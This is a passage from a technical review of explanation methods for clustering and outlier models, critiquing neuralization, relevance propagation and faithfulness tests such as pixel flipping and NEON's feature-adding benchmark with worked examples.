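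Suppose two tight clusters differ by 10 in one feature and by 1 in another, and DBSCAN uses a radius of 2. Without the first feature, DBSCAN would merge the clusters, so its result depends on that feature. A decision tree could separate the clusters perfectly using only the second feature, and an explanation of the tree would then credit the wrong one. For a point at the centre of its cluster, a surrogate based on squared distances would give the first feature 99% of the relevance, because the squared differences are 100 and 1.

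The argument is weaker where the algorithms differ in more than their metric. For example, with a radius of 1 and a minimum of two points, DBSCAN puts points at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10 in one cluster. Without the point at 5, it finds two clusters, so the points 0 and 10 are together because of the unbroken chain between them. The surrogate takes the cluster as given, and its explanation for the point 0 depends almost entirely on the nearest members. It can show why a point is nearer to this cluster than to another, but not why DBSCAN treats these points as one cluster.

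DBSCAN assigns only the points it was run on, so it gives no boundary for new points that kernel k-means could match. *Sonic* (2024), a study of attacks on clustering algorithms, notes that adding points means recomputing the whole clustering. *ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the clustering fixed and assigns a new point to a cluster if one of that cluster's core points lies within ε. Kernel k-means can imitate this rule well, because with every core point as a support vector and a very narrow kernel, $D_c$ is practically the squared distance to the nearest core point. But kernel k-means assigns every point to some cluster, so noise would need a separate score, such as the distance to the nearest core point minus ε.

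Matthews and colleagues also provide evidence on ordinary classifiers as surrogates. On 30 datasets, they looked for counterfactuals, altered versions of a point that DBSCAN would place in a different, chosen cluster. One method, Growing Spheres, searched using a classifier trained to predict the DBSCAN clusters. An average of only 32% of its results were correct when checked against DBSCAN itself. They attribute such failures to the classifier's smooth boundaries, which do not follow DBSCAN's density rule.

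That explanation is incomplete. DiCE, another search method that used a surrogate classifier, was right every time on 23 datasets, failed completely on six and has no result for one. Growing Spheres, which used no surrogate, did even worse, failing on 28 of the 30 datasets. The search method evidently matters as much as the surrogate. The study also did not try kernel k-means as a surrogate, so the claim that it stays closer to the original remains untested. One could test this by adding an irrelevant feature that DBSCAN relies on, fitting both kinds of surrogate and checking which explanations reveal that feature.

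For spectral clustering, the proposal has the best prospects, because kernel k-means is itself a variant that skips a normalisation and the reduction to a few coordinates. Kłopotek, Wierzchoń and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Graph Spectral Clustering For Text Embeddings*, use a similar connection. They show that spectral clustering of documents gives approximately the same clusters as k-means on the documents' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. Each document vector $g(\delta)$ is a weighted sum of word vectors $g(w)$, so its similarity to a centroid splits exactly into one term per word:

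$$g(\delta)^\top\mu_C=\sum_{w\in\delta}\text{weight}(w)\;g(w)^\top\mu_C.$$

The words with the largest terms serve as the explanation. Unlike the membership score, this formula leaves out the competing clusters, so a word that fits every cluster equally well can still rank first. Kłopotek and colleagues also leave out the centroid's squared length because they consider it uninformative about membership. But the squared length differs between clusters and helps determine which centroid is nearest, as in kernel k-means. *Rough Sets for Explainability of Spectral Graph Clustering* (2025) adds that even explainable algorithms often provide no clear reason why a point near a boundary belongs to its cluster.

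### What a network groups together in an image

Kauffmann and colleagues demonstrated their method in three settings. Two involve VGG-16, whose layers form five blocks. They fed the network a single picture of 448 by 448 pixels and treated each location in a block's output as a data point, which gives 3,136 points after block 3 and 196 after block 5. They sorted the points into eight clusters with k-means and propagated the membership scores back to the pixels to produce one heatmap per cluster.

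For a drawing of a spiral, the clusters at block 3 grouped edges by orientation and colour. Horizontal and vertical edges had narrow clusters, while other angles shared broader ones. At block 4, the clusters followed the angle of the curve. In a painting of dogs playing poker, block 3 grouped the green background, the fur and various edges. Block 5 had clusters for the lamp, a picture on the wall and the dogs, though the dog cluster left out most of the fur. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 gradually builds up a representation of curvature and becomes insensitive to details such as texture.

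Eight heatmaps are easier to read than hundreds of feature maps, but each clustering describes only one image. A spiral consists of little besides curved edges, so almost any clustering of it would follow curvature. Supporting the general claim about VGG-16 would require finding the same clusters across many images.

The experiment on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, is more systematic. Kauffmann and colleagues used four clusters per image, the average number of objects. They paired the cluster heatmaps with the object masks to maximise the total cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, and averaged the result over the pairs. Heatmaps of the four most active feature maps or locations matched the masks less well than the cluster heatmaps at every block. NetDissect, a method that uses labelled concepts, also matched less well, except at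 block 5, where a variant that groups its concept maps into four clusters did better.

At block 5, the authors show a good example with a score of 0.61, a typical one with 0.32 and a poor one with 0.11. The match was best in the lower layers, where clusters reflect colour and texture, so a simpler method might match the masks as well. The experiment did not test this, either by colouring each location by its cluster number, without relevance scores, or by clustering the raw pixel colours. If either matched the masks equally well, the result would show that objects tend to have uniform colours and textures, and the propagation would have added nothing.

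### Do highlighted words justify a cluster?

The third demonstration uses 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages posted to 20 mailing lists around 1996. Kauffmann and colleagues removed headers, footers, quotations and very common words, then represented each message by the average of its word embeddings. They trained kernel k-means with ten support vectors per cluster, starting from the true groups. Because averaging is linear, they could merge the averaging step with the network's first layer and obtain one relevance score per word instead of one per embedding dimension.

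The clusters agreed poorly with the mailing lists. The adjusted Rand index was 32%. This index measures how often two groupings agree about pairs of messages, and it averages zero for random groupings. Even a model trained with its assignments fixed to the true groups reached only 45%, so much of the disagreement comes from the representation and the model. The rest arose during training, which started from the true groups but moved away from them.

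The highlighted words nevertheless made the clusters look sensible. One cluster contained a message about versions of the program Ghostscript, from a Windows list, and a message about versions of DOS, from a sales list. The word "version" was highlighted in both. Another cluster contained a message about the orbit of Mercury and a message from an atheism list that compared morals with atoms. The highlighted words there included "Einstein", "atoms" and "motion". Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the usual validation would have rejected these clusters, but that the explanations support them.

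They have a point about the index, which counts both pairs as errors even though the members of each pair have something in common. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) offers a possible reason. It proves, under its assumptions, that k-means on document embeddings groups documents by their main topic if that topic is dominant enough. In a more general case, the clusters can instead reflect types of topic mixture, and the number of clusters may differ from the number of topics. A message that uses physics to discuss morals is one such mixture.

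But highlighted words could make almost any grouping look reasonable. A message has a positive score for its own cluster, so some of its words will normally receive positive relevance, whatever else the cluster contains. A reader who knows that two messages share a cluster will look for a connection between those words and will often find one. Kauffmann and colleagues also selected the four messages they show, so these could be typical of the cases where the clusters disagree with the mailing lists or among the few that make sense.

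*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the same danger when a language model names clusters. The model can give a fluent, plausible name to texts that only share some vocabulary, and a second model given the same evidence may approve it. The paper therefore tests separately whether the evidence contains a recognisable concept and whether the name fits it at least as well as names that people choose.

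The newsgroups experiment lacks a control with random groups. One would shuffle the labels, which keeps the group sizes, and train the model with its assignments fixed to these random groups, as in the original experiment with the true ones. Readers would then see pairs of messages from this model and from the real one, with the words highlighted, without knowing which model was which. If the readers found both equally convincing, the highlighting would be no evidence for the real clusters. *ASTRA* (2026), which clusters descriptions of 78 art and technology institutions, includes similar controls with shuffled labels, institutions and words.

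A stricter test is to predict which cluster a new text belongs to. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), a language model described 64 clusters of texts from a few examples, then matched new texts to the descriptions. It was right 56% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. Readers could take a similar test with 20 newsgroup clusters, where chance would be 5%, seeing only the highlighted words of other messages in each cluster. Repeating the test with randomly chosen words from the same messages would show how much the relevance scores contribute.

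The choice of examples also has a large effect. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) gave GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and one from another, and asked it to find the intruder. Guessing would give an accuracy of 20%. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 94.3% when the four sentences came from the centre of the cluster and the intruder from the closest neighbouring cluster, but it fell to 72.4% when the four were random members of the cluster. Hand-picked messages can therefore make a cluster look considerably more coherent than it is, so a fair version of the newsgroup demonstration would draw its messages at random.

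## What a relevance score means without a label

In the newsgroups experiment, the relevance score for the highlighted word "version" indicates that the word brings the message closer to its assigned cluster than to the competing ones. This is not enough to conclude that the cluster is about software versions.

For a one-class SVM, a feature's relevance score measures how far the point departs from nearby support vectors in that feature. For a clustering model, the score is contrastive because it measures how strongly the feature supports placing the point in its assigned cluster rather than in another.

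Neither score identifies what caused the data point. Customer 339's 15,601 units of frozen products would receive the same relevance whether the customer owned a chain of freezer shops or a clerk had typed the figure into the wrong column. The cluster score also does not describe what the cluster is about, because it leaves out everything the clusters share.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a biologist clusters birds by wing length, beak length and number of legs. Every centroid has the value 2 for legs, so legs have zero weight and receive no relevance, even though two legs are typical of every cluster. If a faulty record gives a bird 40 legs, the extra legs add the same amount to its distance from every centroid, so legs still receive no relevance and the cluster explanation looks normal. The error would strongly affect an outlier score, but a user who has only the cluster explanation could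 miss it.

The cluster score also depends on the competing clusters. In the earlier example, the point (1, 1) belongs to the cluster at (0, 0), and its features score 7.05 and 0.95 against competitors at (4, 0) and (0, 6). If we delete the centroid (4, 0), the scores become 0 and 24, although neither the point nor its own centroid has moved. Both explanations are correct, but they compare the point's cluster with different sets of competitors, and those sets depend on how many clusters the user chooses. Someone who wants scores that don't depend on the other clusters can explain a single difference $h_k$. The scores are 8 and 0 against (4, 0) alone, and 0 and 24 against (0, 6) alone.

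One-class scores can shift in a similar way. With support vectors at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the features of the point (2, 3) received scores of 0.19 and 4.38. With (0, 0) as the only support vector, they would receive 2 and 4.5. The first feature scores higher in the second model because no support vector shares its value of 2.

Features that are normal only in combination pose a harder problem. For example, a one-class SVM might have σ = 1 and three equally weighted support vectors on the diagonal, at (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2).

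| Point | What is unusual | Outlierness | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | The combination | 5.06 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| (4, 4) | Both values | 5.10 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The relevance scores at (2, −2) and (4, 4) are almost identical, even though the first point combines two ordinary values in an odd way and the second has two values that are too high but match each other as they should. The scores could also mislead an analyst into looking for two faults at (2, −2), where correcting either feature would put the point on a support vector.

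Shapley values would not help, because any method that treats the two features alike must split the score evenly at (2, −2). *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends attributing the output to groups instead. A single group score would show that the two features belong together, but it would still not distinguish (2, −2) from (4, 4).

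A change of coordinates does separate them. We can add a layer that replaces the features with their sum and their difference, scaled so that all distances stay the same. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used the same approach for spatial frequencies. At (2, −2), the difference then receives 98% of the relevance that reaches the features, and at (4, 4) the sum receives nearly all of it. However, the analyst has to know which combinations to look for, which is harder when there are many features.

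Finally, the scores depend on units. Suppose four points form a rectangle that is 2 units long in the first feature and 1 yard wide in the second. The best two-cluster k-means solution separates the points by the first feature. Converting yards to feet makes the width 3, and the best solution then separates the points by the second feature.

Rescaling a feature can change the explanation even if the clusters stay the same. Halving the second feature in the three-centroid example moves the third centroid to (0, 3) and the point to (1, 0.5). With β still at 1/8, the scores change from 7.05 and 0.95 to 2.63 and 3.37, which reverses their order. Kauffmann and colleagues claim invariance only under translation, which shifts every data point by the same amount.

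Rescaling a feature changes the distances the model uses to make decisions, so a correct explanation must change too. But the scores then depend on a choice of units that the user may have made without much thought. The learned covariance that Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon reject would remove this dependence, because the Mahalanobis distance stays the same when a feature's unit changes.

### Agreement with Shapley values

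The scores depend on many choices, so independent support for the rules would be useful. Kauffmann and colleagues prove that their two rules for k-means agree with Shapley values in special cases.

Their first result is that the equal shares at β = 0 are the Shapley value of the minimum. The proof is that the minimum stays at zero as long as any $h_k$ is still at its reference value of zero, so only the last input to join changes it. Each of the $K-1$ competitors comes last in the same fraction of all orders, so each gets $f_c/(K-1)$.

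The reference value corresponds to a data point that is equally far from all centroids. In the three-centroid example, this is the point (2, 3). Kauffmann and colleagues note that such a point may not exist when there are few dimensions. For example, four centroids in a plane have such a point only if they all lie on one circle.

The second result covers models with two clusters. There is only one competitor, so β has no effect and the score is a single linear function. In a linear function, a feature has the same effect regardless of which features were added before it, so its Shapley value is $w_i(x_i-\tilde x_i)$. With the midpoint between the centroids as the reference point, this is exactly the directional rule.

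Although each step agrees with a Shapley value, the two steps together are not guaranteed to do so in models with more clusters. Suppose the point (1, 1) belongs to a cluster at (0, 0), and the competitors are at (4, 0) and (4, 4). The differences $h_k$ are 8 and 16, so the membership score is 8. With β = 0, each competitor receives 4. The first competitor's share goes entirely to feature 1, and the second's is split evenly between the two features, so the final scores are 6 and 2. The Shapley values of the whole function, measured from the equidistant point (2, 2), are 8 and 0. Moving feature 1 from 2 to 1 raises the membership score from 0 to 8, and moving feature 2 adds nothing, whether it is moved before or after feature 1.

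The recommended β is also not zero, so most practical uses lack Shapley support, including k-means with three or more clusters at the recommended β, kernel k-means and deep clustering. The one-class SVM has it only in the trivial case of a single support vector with weight 1, where the score is a sum of one squared difference per feature. Where Shapley support is missing, the reasons to use the rules are their continuity, low computing requirements and performance in tests.

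### One function, several networks

The most serious objection to neuralization is that many different networks compute the same function, and propagation may explain each one differently because it follows the network's layers. Integrated gradients and Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend only on the function. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon acknowledge that two rival methods for explaining outliers have this advantage, which they call implementation invariance.

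Kernel k-means is a useful test case because the 2019 version of the clustering paper gives two networks for the same score, a naive one that computes distances first and an improved one that starts with pairwise comparisons. Kauffmann and colleagues give propagation rules only for the improved network, but rules for the naive one are easy to supply. The basic LRP rule can handle the subtraction, the min-take-most rule can handle the pooling, and squared differences can be used for the distances.

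Suppose the assigned cluster has one support vector, at (0, 0), its only competitor has two, at (2, 0) and (0, 3), and σ = 1. Without the additive constants of the 2019 version, both networks give the point (0.5, 0.5) a membership score of 3.13.

| Network | Treatment of weakly active neurons | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances first | None needed | 2.65 | 0.49 | 3.13 |
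| Comparisons first | Pass on all relevance | 2.76 | 0.37 | 3.13 |
| Comparisons first | Rescale relevance, as in the 2021 version | 1.76 | 0.72 | 2.48 |

All three versions rank feature 1 first, but its share of the total ranges from 71% to 88%. The networks and the clustering model agree on every possible data point, so no amount of data could show which explanation is right.

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the network should fit the problem. For one-class SVMs, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon call finding a natural architecture a crucial aspect of the method. For kernel k-means, Kauffmann and colleagues cite the improved network's directional first layer, its closer resemblance to the network for standard k-means, and its larger number of neurons, which may allow a more detailed analysis.

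"Natural" is a vague criterion. A firmer argument for their choice is that a feature the function ignores should receive zero relevance. If we add a third feature that is 0 for every support vector and 3 for the point, it increases all squared distances by 9 and cannot affect the membership score. The network that starts with comparisons gives this feature a relevance of exactly zero, but the network that starts with distances gives it 0.58. Requiring zero relevance for ignored features therefore rules out the naive network with these rules, and the requirement concerns only the function.

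It does not leave a unique winner, though. In the three-centroid example, we could list the competitor at (0, 6) twice. The function would not change, because the minimum of 8, 24 and 24 is still 8, and the duplicate makes no difference at any other data point either. But the min-take-most rule would give each copy a share, and with β at 1/8 the feature scores would change from 7.05 and 0.95 to 6.30 and 1.70. Exact duplicates are unlikely in practice, but near duplicates arise when the user asks for too many clusters and k-means splits a natural group into two neighbouring halves. Every feature that separates the point from that group then gains relevance.

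A trained neural network's layers are the steps of its computation, which is a good reason to base the explanation on them. K-means software computes distances and picks the smallest, which is closer to the naive network than to the improved one. The improved network is a reconstruction built for explanation, so its structure is better understood as part of the question the relevance scores answer than as a fact about the model.

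Implementation invariance removes only one source of disagreement, because methods that depend only on the function can still give different scores. In an earlier example, integrated gradients gave 8 and 4, while Shapley values gave 6 and 6 for the same function. Both methods also require a choice of reference point.

### Critiques of deep Taylor decomposition

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that deep Taylor decomposition does not reduce this freedom, although it was meant to do so by deriving the propagation rules from a theorem. They consider networks of $\max(0,\cdot)$ neurons, which are linear within each of many small regions of the input space but change slope from one region to the next. A first-order Taylor expansion of such a network is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input.

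They prove that applying the expansion layer by layer, instead of to the whole network, cannot enlarge these regions. The explanation then depends on whether the root points change with the input. If they stay constant when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to multiplying the slope of the whole network by the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is gradient × input, a simple method whose instability deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to overcome. If the root points move with the input, their own slopes enter the calculation, and a suitable choice of root points can produce any explanation.

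Sixt and Landgraf explicitly computed the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a small three-layer network. Many of the root points implied by the standard rules lay outside the required region. Some even gave the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two points could not explain the output. The experiment is enough to refute a general claim, but because the network had random, untrained weights, it gives little evidence of how often the problem occurs in trained networks.

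Sixt and Landgraf also examined a defence of the method. In 2020, Sixt and others had reported that heatmaps hardly respond to a network's later layers. Arras and colleagues claimed in 2022 that the method's explanations do not have this problem. Sixt and Landgraf repeated part of the 2022 study, which uses a network that answers questions about pictures. With a rule that ignores negative contributions, the heatmaps for a correct answer, an incorrect answer and a different question looked the same.

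In k-means, which is distance-based, the problem of regions disappears in the first layer, because each $h_k$ is linear everywhere and an expansion from any root point is exact. But the scores still depend on which root point is chosen. Suppose a cluster's centroid is at (0, 0) and its only competitor's is at (4, 4), so that the point (1, 1) has a membership score of 16. Measured from the midpoint (2, 2), each feature scores 8. Measured from (13.5, −9.5), which is also equally far from both centroids, the features score 100 and −84. Moving the root point along the boundary can produce any pair of scores that adds up to 16. Only a feature with zero weight is unaffected, since it scores zero from every root point.

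The Taylor expansion therefore gives no reason to use the midpoint, so that choice depends entirely on the contrastive question. The adjustable reference point that Bley and colleagues introduced for supervised models makes the choice explicit.

Sixt and Landgraf's result for constant root points also has a counterpart in k-means. With a hard minimum, multiplying the slope by the difference from the midpoint gives (8, 0) in the three-centroid example. This calculation is the baseline called nearest centroid analysis. The full method adds only the softened sharing among competing centroids. No Taylor expansion of the hard minimum yields that sharing, so it needs its own justification.

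The one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel is smooth, so it has no linear regions. The first step of the one-class explanation method is an exact expansion, and the second uses integrated gradients, which leave no remainder. But Sixt and Landgraf show that with smooth neurons, each further layer of the decomposition introduces higher-order derivatives, whose behaviour is unclear. The one-class method avoids these derivatives only by approximating each support vector's share as a constant.

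Models that use a deep network to extract features are more exposed to the original criticism. For VGG-16, Kauffmann and colleagues used LRP-γ with γ between 0.1 and 0.25. These small values may reduce the problem, because larger ones would bring the rule closer to z⁺, for which the insensitivity to later layers is best documented. Their eight cluster heatmaps for the poker painting look different, but they would differ even if the later layers hardly mattered. Each cluster covers different locations in the image, so the relevance starts from different places. Randomising the weights of the later layers while keeping the starting locations fixed would be a better check than comparing the heatmaps.

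### What scores cannot tell about changes to a point

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two conclusions people often draw from relevance scores can be no better than random guessing: that increasing a feature with a positive score would increase the output, and that a feature with a score of zero does not matter. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a set of reference points. It is linear if, when a function is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the score it would have on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values.

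The proof relies on the distance between the data point and the reference. If the scores are meant to show whether the output rises or falls with a feature near the point, one can take a function that rises there and another that falls. Both can then be adjusted farther from the point until the feature has the same score in each, so a user who sees only the score cannot tell the functions apart.

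Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. They used feature-attribution methods to predict whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. Methods that use only the neighbourhood of the point, such as the plain slope, sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

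The theorem requires a model class rich enough to contain the adjusted functions used in its proof, and the k-means class is too limited. The k-means membership score is a minimum of linear functions, so its slope along any feature can decrease but never increase. If the score is lower at the point than at a smaller reference value of a single feature, it must still be falling along that feature at the point. The adjusted functions would have to turn upwards somewhere, so k-means cannot produce them. With two clusters the score is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues explicitly exempt linear models.

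For one-class SVMs, whether the theorem's warning applies depends on the kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, the outlierness can curve upwards no more sharply than a single squared distance divided by 2σ², so a wide kernel restricts the possible shapes. A narrow kernel with many support vectors can approximate almost any shape, so the warning applies. The theorem does not cover the one-class rule, which is incomplete because some relevance reaches no feature, or the published rule for kernel k-means, which is also incomplete. This does not make their scores any better at predicting the effect of a change. Deep clustering and deep one-class models contain the kind of networks for which the theorem was made, so it applies when they are explained with integrated gradients or SHAP.

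The popular reading of the scores is wrong even where the theorem does not apply. In the three-centroid example, feature 1 scores 7.05 at the point (1, 1), but increasing it lowers the membership score. The feature counts in favour of the cluster because its value lies below the midpoint, and raising it brings the point closer to the competitor. A feature that scores zero can still change the cluster assignment. With a single competitor at (4, 4), feature 1 scores zero at the point (2, 0) because its value is halfway between the centroids, but the point would leave the cluster if this feature rose above 4.

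For questions about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and evaluating the model directly. This is particularly easy for k-means, where the point reaches the boundary with competitor $k$ when feature $i$ changes by $-h_k/w_{ik}$. From (1, 1), feature 1 has to rise by 1 or feature 2 by 2, a much smaller difference than the relevance scores of 7.05 and 0.95 would suggest. For a one-class SVM, one can vary a feature step by step and recompute $g(x)$ until it crosses the threshold ρ. This also answers the operator's question about what would have prevented the alarm.

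## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model computes, whether or not it looks plausible. For image classifiers, researchers usually test this with pixel flipping. They destroy the pixels one at a time, starting with the most relevant, and record the model's output after each step. If the relevance scores are faithful, the output for a class such as "scooter" should fall quickly, because the pixels that contributed most to it are destroyed first.

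### Removing features from an anomaly

Pixel flipping does not work for anomaly detection, because a destroyed pixel can itself be anomalous. In the one-class SVM from the previous section, with σ = 1 and equally weighted support vectors at (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (2, 2), the point (3, 3) has an outlierness of 2.10. Replacing its first feature with 0, an ordinary value, raises the outlierness to 3.47, because the two features no longer match. The score rises whichever feature is replaced first, so the test cannot show whether the explanation ranked the features well.

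Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon repaired the test in 2018 by deleting differences instead of feature values. They describe a point by all its differences $x_i-u_{j,i}$ to the support vectors. Deleting feature $i$ sets its difference to every support vector to zero. With $S$ for the features that remain, the Gaussian score becomes

$$o_S(x)=-\log\sum_{j}\alpha_j\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-u_{j,i})^2\Bigr).$$

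Deleting a feature can only shrink the distances, so the score never rises. If the weights sum to 1, the score is zero once every feature is deleted. For the point (3, 3), it falls from 2.10 to 1.58 after the first deletion and to 0 after the second.

The intermediate steps do not correspond to any real input, since the first feature would have to equal −2, 0 and 2 at the same time. They can still be interpreted for a Gaussian kernel, because $o_S$ is then, up to a constant, the negative log density of the remaining features under a mixture of Gaussians centred on the support vectors. The test therefore measures how unusual the remaining features are when the deleted ones are unknown.

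They ran this test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small colour photographs. They cut the images into patches of 7 by 7 pixels, which gave more than 31 million patches, and trained one-class SVMs on 30,000 of them chosen at random. An image's score was again the sum of its patch scores. They compared their method with five other ways of ordering the pixels:

- sensitivity analysis;
- the squared difference from the nearest support vector;
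- the squared difference from the weighted mean of the support vectors;
- a Sobel filter;
- a random order.

The paper's method lowered the outlierness fastest for every kernel in the main experiment. The nearest support vector came closer to matching it than sensitivity analysis did. The mean difference did better than the Sobel filter and the random order, but none of these three was competitive. The paper reports the results as curves without summary numbers, so it is hard to say how large the advantage was.

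The comparison with the nearest support vector is the most informative, because the two methods differ only in whether they use one support vector or several as reference. In additional tests with more kernels, the two performed more and more alike for exponential kernels. This is because, when one support vector receives nearly all the relevance, feature $i$ receives almost exactly $(x_i-u_i)^2/2\sigma^2$, which ranks the features in the same order as the squared difference. For these kernels, the test therefore adds little to the earlier continuity argument for sharing relevance among support vectors.

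The repaired test also suits some methods better than others. It deletes differences to the support vectors, and both leading methods compute their scores from those differences. This is legitimate in a test of faithfulness, since the SVM computes its output from them too. But the Sobel filter was almost certain to do poorly, because it doesn't use the model and could match it only by chance.

### Two digits side by side

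Pixel flipping tests explanations against the model's own output. Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon also wanted a test in which they knew the cause of each anomaly. They joined two 28-by-28-pixel images side by side. In the training data, the left panel showed a handwritten digit from one class, for example a zero, and the right panel was blank. They trained a separate one-class SVM for each of the ten digit classes and explained the models' outputs for three kinds of data point.

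| Point | Left panel | Right panel | Where relevance should fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlier | New example of the training digit | Blank | Nowhere |
| Type I outlier | New example of the training digit | A different digit | Right |
| Type II outlier | A different digit | A different digit | Both |

The comparison model was a Gaussian distribution with a separate variance for each pixel and no correlations. Its negative log-likelihood splits exactly into one term per pixel, $(x_i-\mu_i)^2/2\sigma_i^2$. Both models gave inliers little relevance and correctly placed the relevance of type I outliers in the right panel. For type II outliers, the SVM's relevance covered both panels, while the Gaussian model assigned little relevance to the left one.

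The learned variances described earlier cause this. In the blank right panel, the variance is zero apart from a small constant that the researchers add to avoid dividing by zero. If this constant is 100 and a pixel in the left panel has a variance of 8,000, a deviation of 255 scores 325 on the right and 4 on the left.

The authors call the Gaussian split incorrect, on the same Euclidean premise they used to exclude learned covariances. Some of the ground truth does not depend on that premise. Anyone would agree that a type I outlier is odd only on the right and that both panels of a type II outlier are wrong. But how much relevance each panel should get does depend on it. Ink in a place that was blank in every training image is arguably far more surprising than a three where a zero should be, since handwritten zeros already vary a great deal. Someone who takes this view would accept the Gaussian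 split.

The Gaussian explanation is also perfectly faithful, because it exactly decomposes that model's score. The experiment therefore compares what the two models score as anomalous, and it cannot show that either explanation is unfaithful. It does show that the SVM's relevance falls on the panels that the researchers altered.

Even that was fairly easy for the SVM. Every support vector has a blank right panel, so ink there adds the same amount to all distances and leaves the support vectors' shares unchanged. The score is therefore a sum of two parts, one for each panel. A harder version would train on matching pairs of digits and then break the match, so that neither panel would be odd by itself.

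*XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that tests attribution methods on small models with known answers, calculates the correct attributions relative to a stated baseline input. The digit experiment also assumes a baseline, a typical training image, but doesn't state it, and its choice of metric is a further assumption.

### Adding features to a cluster member

For clustering, Kauffmann and colleagues run the test in reverse, starting with an empty data point and adding the original point's features in order of relevance. After each addition, they fill in the missing features and check whether the clustering model assigns the result to the original cluster. They scale the area under the resulting curve (AUC) to run from 0 to 100. If the explanation is good, adding only a few features should be enough to restore the original cluster.

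A density model trained on the data fills in the missing values. It picks a training point at random, favouring points whose values are close to the known ones, and copies that point's values for the missing features, adding some noise. This produces more realistic points than filling the gaps with zeros. Because the filling is random, the procedure is repeated several times and the results are averaged. For the deep clustering models, the missing values are set to zero, and the features are 256 feature maps from the third block of VGG-16 instead of pixels.

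They compared NEON with seven baselines on 16 combinations of data and model. One baseline, prediction difference analysis, removes one feature at a time and records the effect on the decision. Integrated gradients started from the origin and used ten steps. The table shows seven of the combinations, with the best of the remaining baselines in the column before NEON.

| Data and model | Features | Clusters | Random order | Squared feature values | Best other baseline | NEON |
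|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, k-means | 13 | 6 | 78.36 | 85.04 | 85.87 | 87.23 |
| Census, k-means | 68 | 7 | 90.71 | 95.12 | 93.82 | 95.21 |
| Hepatitis C, k-means | 11 | 8 | 61.16 | 74.04 | 77.56 | 80.19 |
| Sales, kernel k-means | 52 | 6 | 82.30 | 87.28 | 86.72 | 87.21 |
| Newsgroups, kernel k-means | 300 | 20 | 40.07 | 42.83 | 51.55 | 54.50 |
| Photographs, SCAN | 256 | 10 | 58.66 | 68.54 | 75.69 | 85.76 |
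| Photographs, SCAN | 256 | 1,000 | 22.98 | 32.45 | 27.63 | 23.40 |

NEON came first in 14 of the 16 cases. Its largest lead, nearly 12 points, was on 100 k-means clusters in the features of a VGG-16 trained on labelled photographs. On SCAN with 10 clusters, it beat the best baseline, prediction difference analysis, by 10 points. On the wine data, prediction difference analysis scored only 77.01, below the random order. Removing one feature often leaves a point in its cluster, which gives the method little information about which features matter.

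The test also gives some support for the softened sharing among competing clusters, which the Taylor expansion could not justify. NEON beat nearest centroid analysis, which lacks this sharing, by 1.7 to 4.0 points on all five k-means datasets. This is plausible because the model assigns a partly filled-in point correctly only when the point is closer to its own cluster than to every competitor, and a ranking based only on the nearest competitor can miss a feature that separates the point from another cluster.

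### A baseline that ignores the model

The squared feature values are the most troubling baseline. They don't use the clustering model at all, yet they narrowly beat NEON on the sales data and came within half a point of it on the census data and on a dataset from a water treatment plant.

Squared feature values contain some useful information. Kauffmann and colleagues standardised the tabular data to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so a squared value measures how far a feature lies from the average. A point's most extreme features often also set its cluster apart from the others.

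The density model also helps identify the cluster. Suppose one cluster contains points at (−5, 0) and another contains points at (5, 3) and (5, −3). The centroids are (−5, 0) and (5, 0), so k-means ignores the second feature and NEON gives it zero relevance. But if only the second feature of the point (5, 3) is known, a narrow density model can fill in 5 for the first, and k-means then assigns the point correctly. An explanation that ranks the ignored feature first would get a perfect score, as would NEON. The test therefore measures how quickly the features identify the cluster, given how features go together in the data, which is related to faithfulness but not the same thing.

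A random order can score 90.71 on the census data because, when features are closely related, almost any handful of them is enough for the density model to predict the rest. All methods therefore get similar scores near the top of the scale.

Squared values are therefore a better baseline than a random order, because only the excess over them can come from knowledge of the model. The excess is 17.2 points for SCAN with 10 clusters and 2.2 for wine, but only 0.1 for the census data. When the excess is small, the test cannot distinguish a faithful explanation from one that only ranks features by their squared values. The explanation may still be faithful, since the features that the model relies on may also be the extreme ones.

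With 1,000 SCAN clusters, NEON scored 9 points below the squared values and barely beat the random order. The 5,000 images averaged five per cluster, and assignment to such a small group probably depends on many details. The missing feature maps were set to zero, and the squared values rank the most active maps first, so each step restores as much of the original signal as possible. Integrated gradients scored only 6.83, far below the random order.

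Kauffmann and colleagues report that NEON ranks first again if they raise γ, the LRP parameter that favours positive contributions, above the 0.1 they used for the table. Users could do the same, since the test needs no labels. But once someone has chosen γ to maximise the AUC, the AUC is no longer independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. A fair comparison would choose γ on some images, test on others, and tune the baselines' settings just as carefully, for example the starting point of integrated gradients.

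### Sensitivity to β and running time

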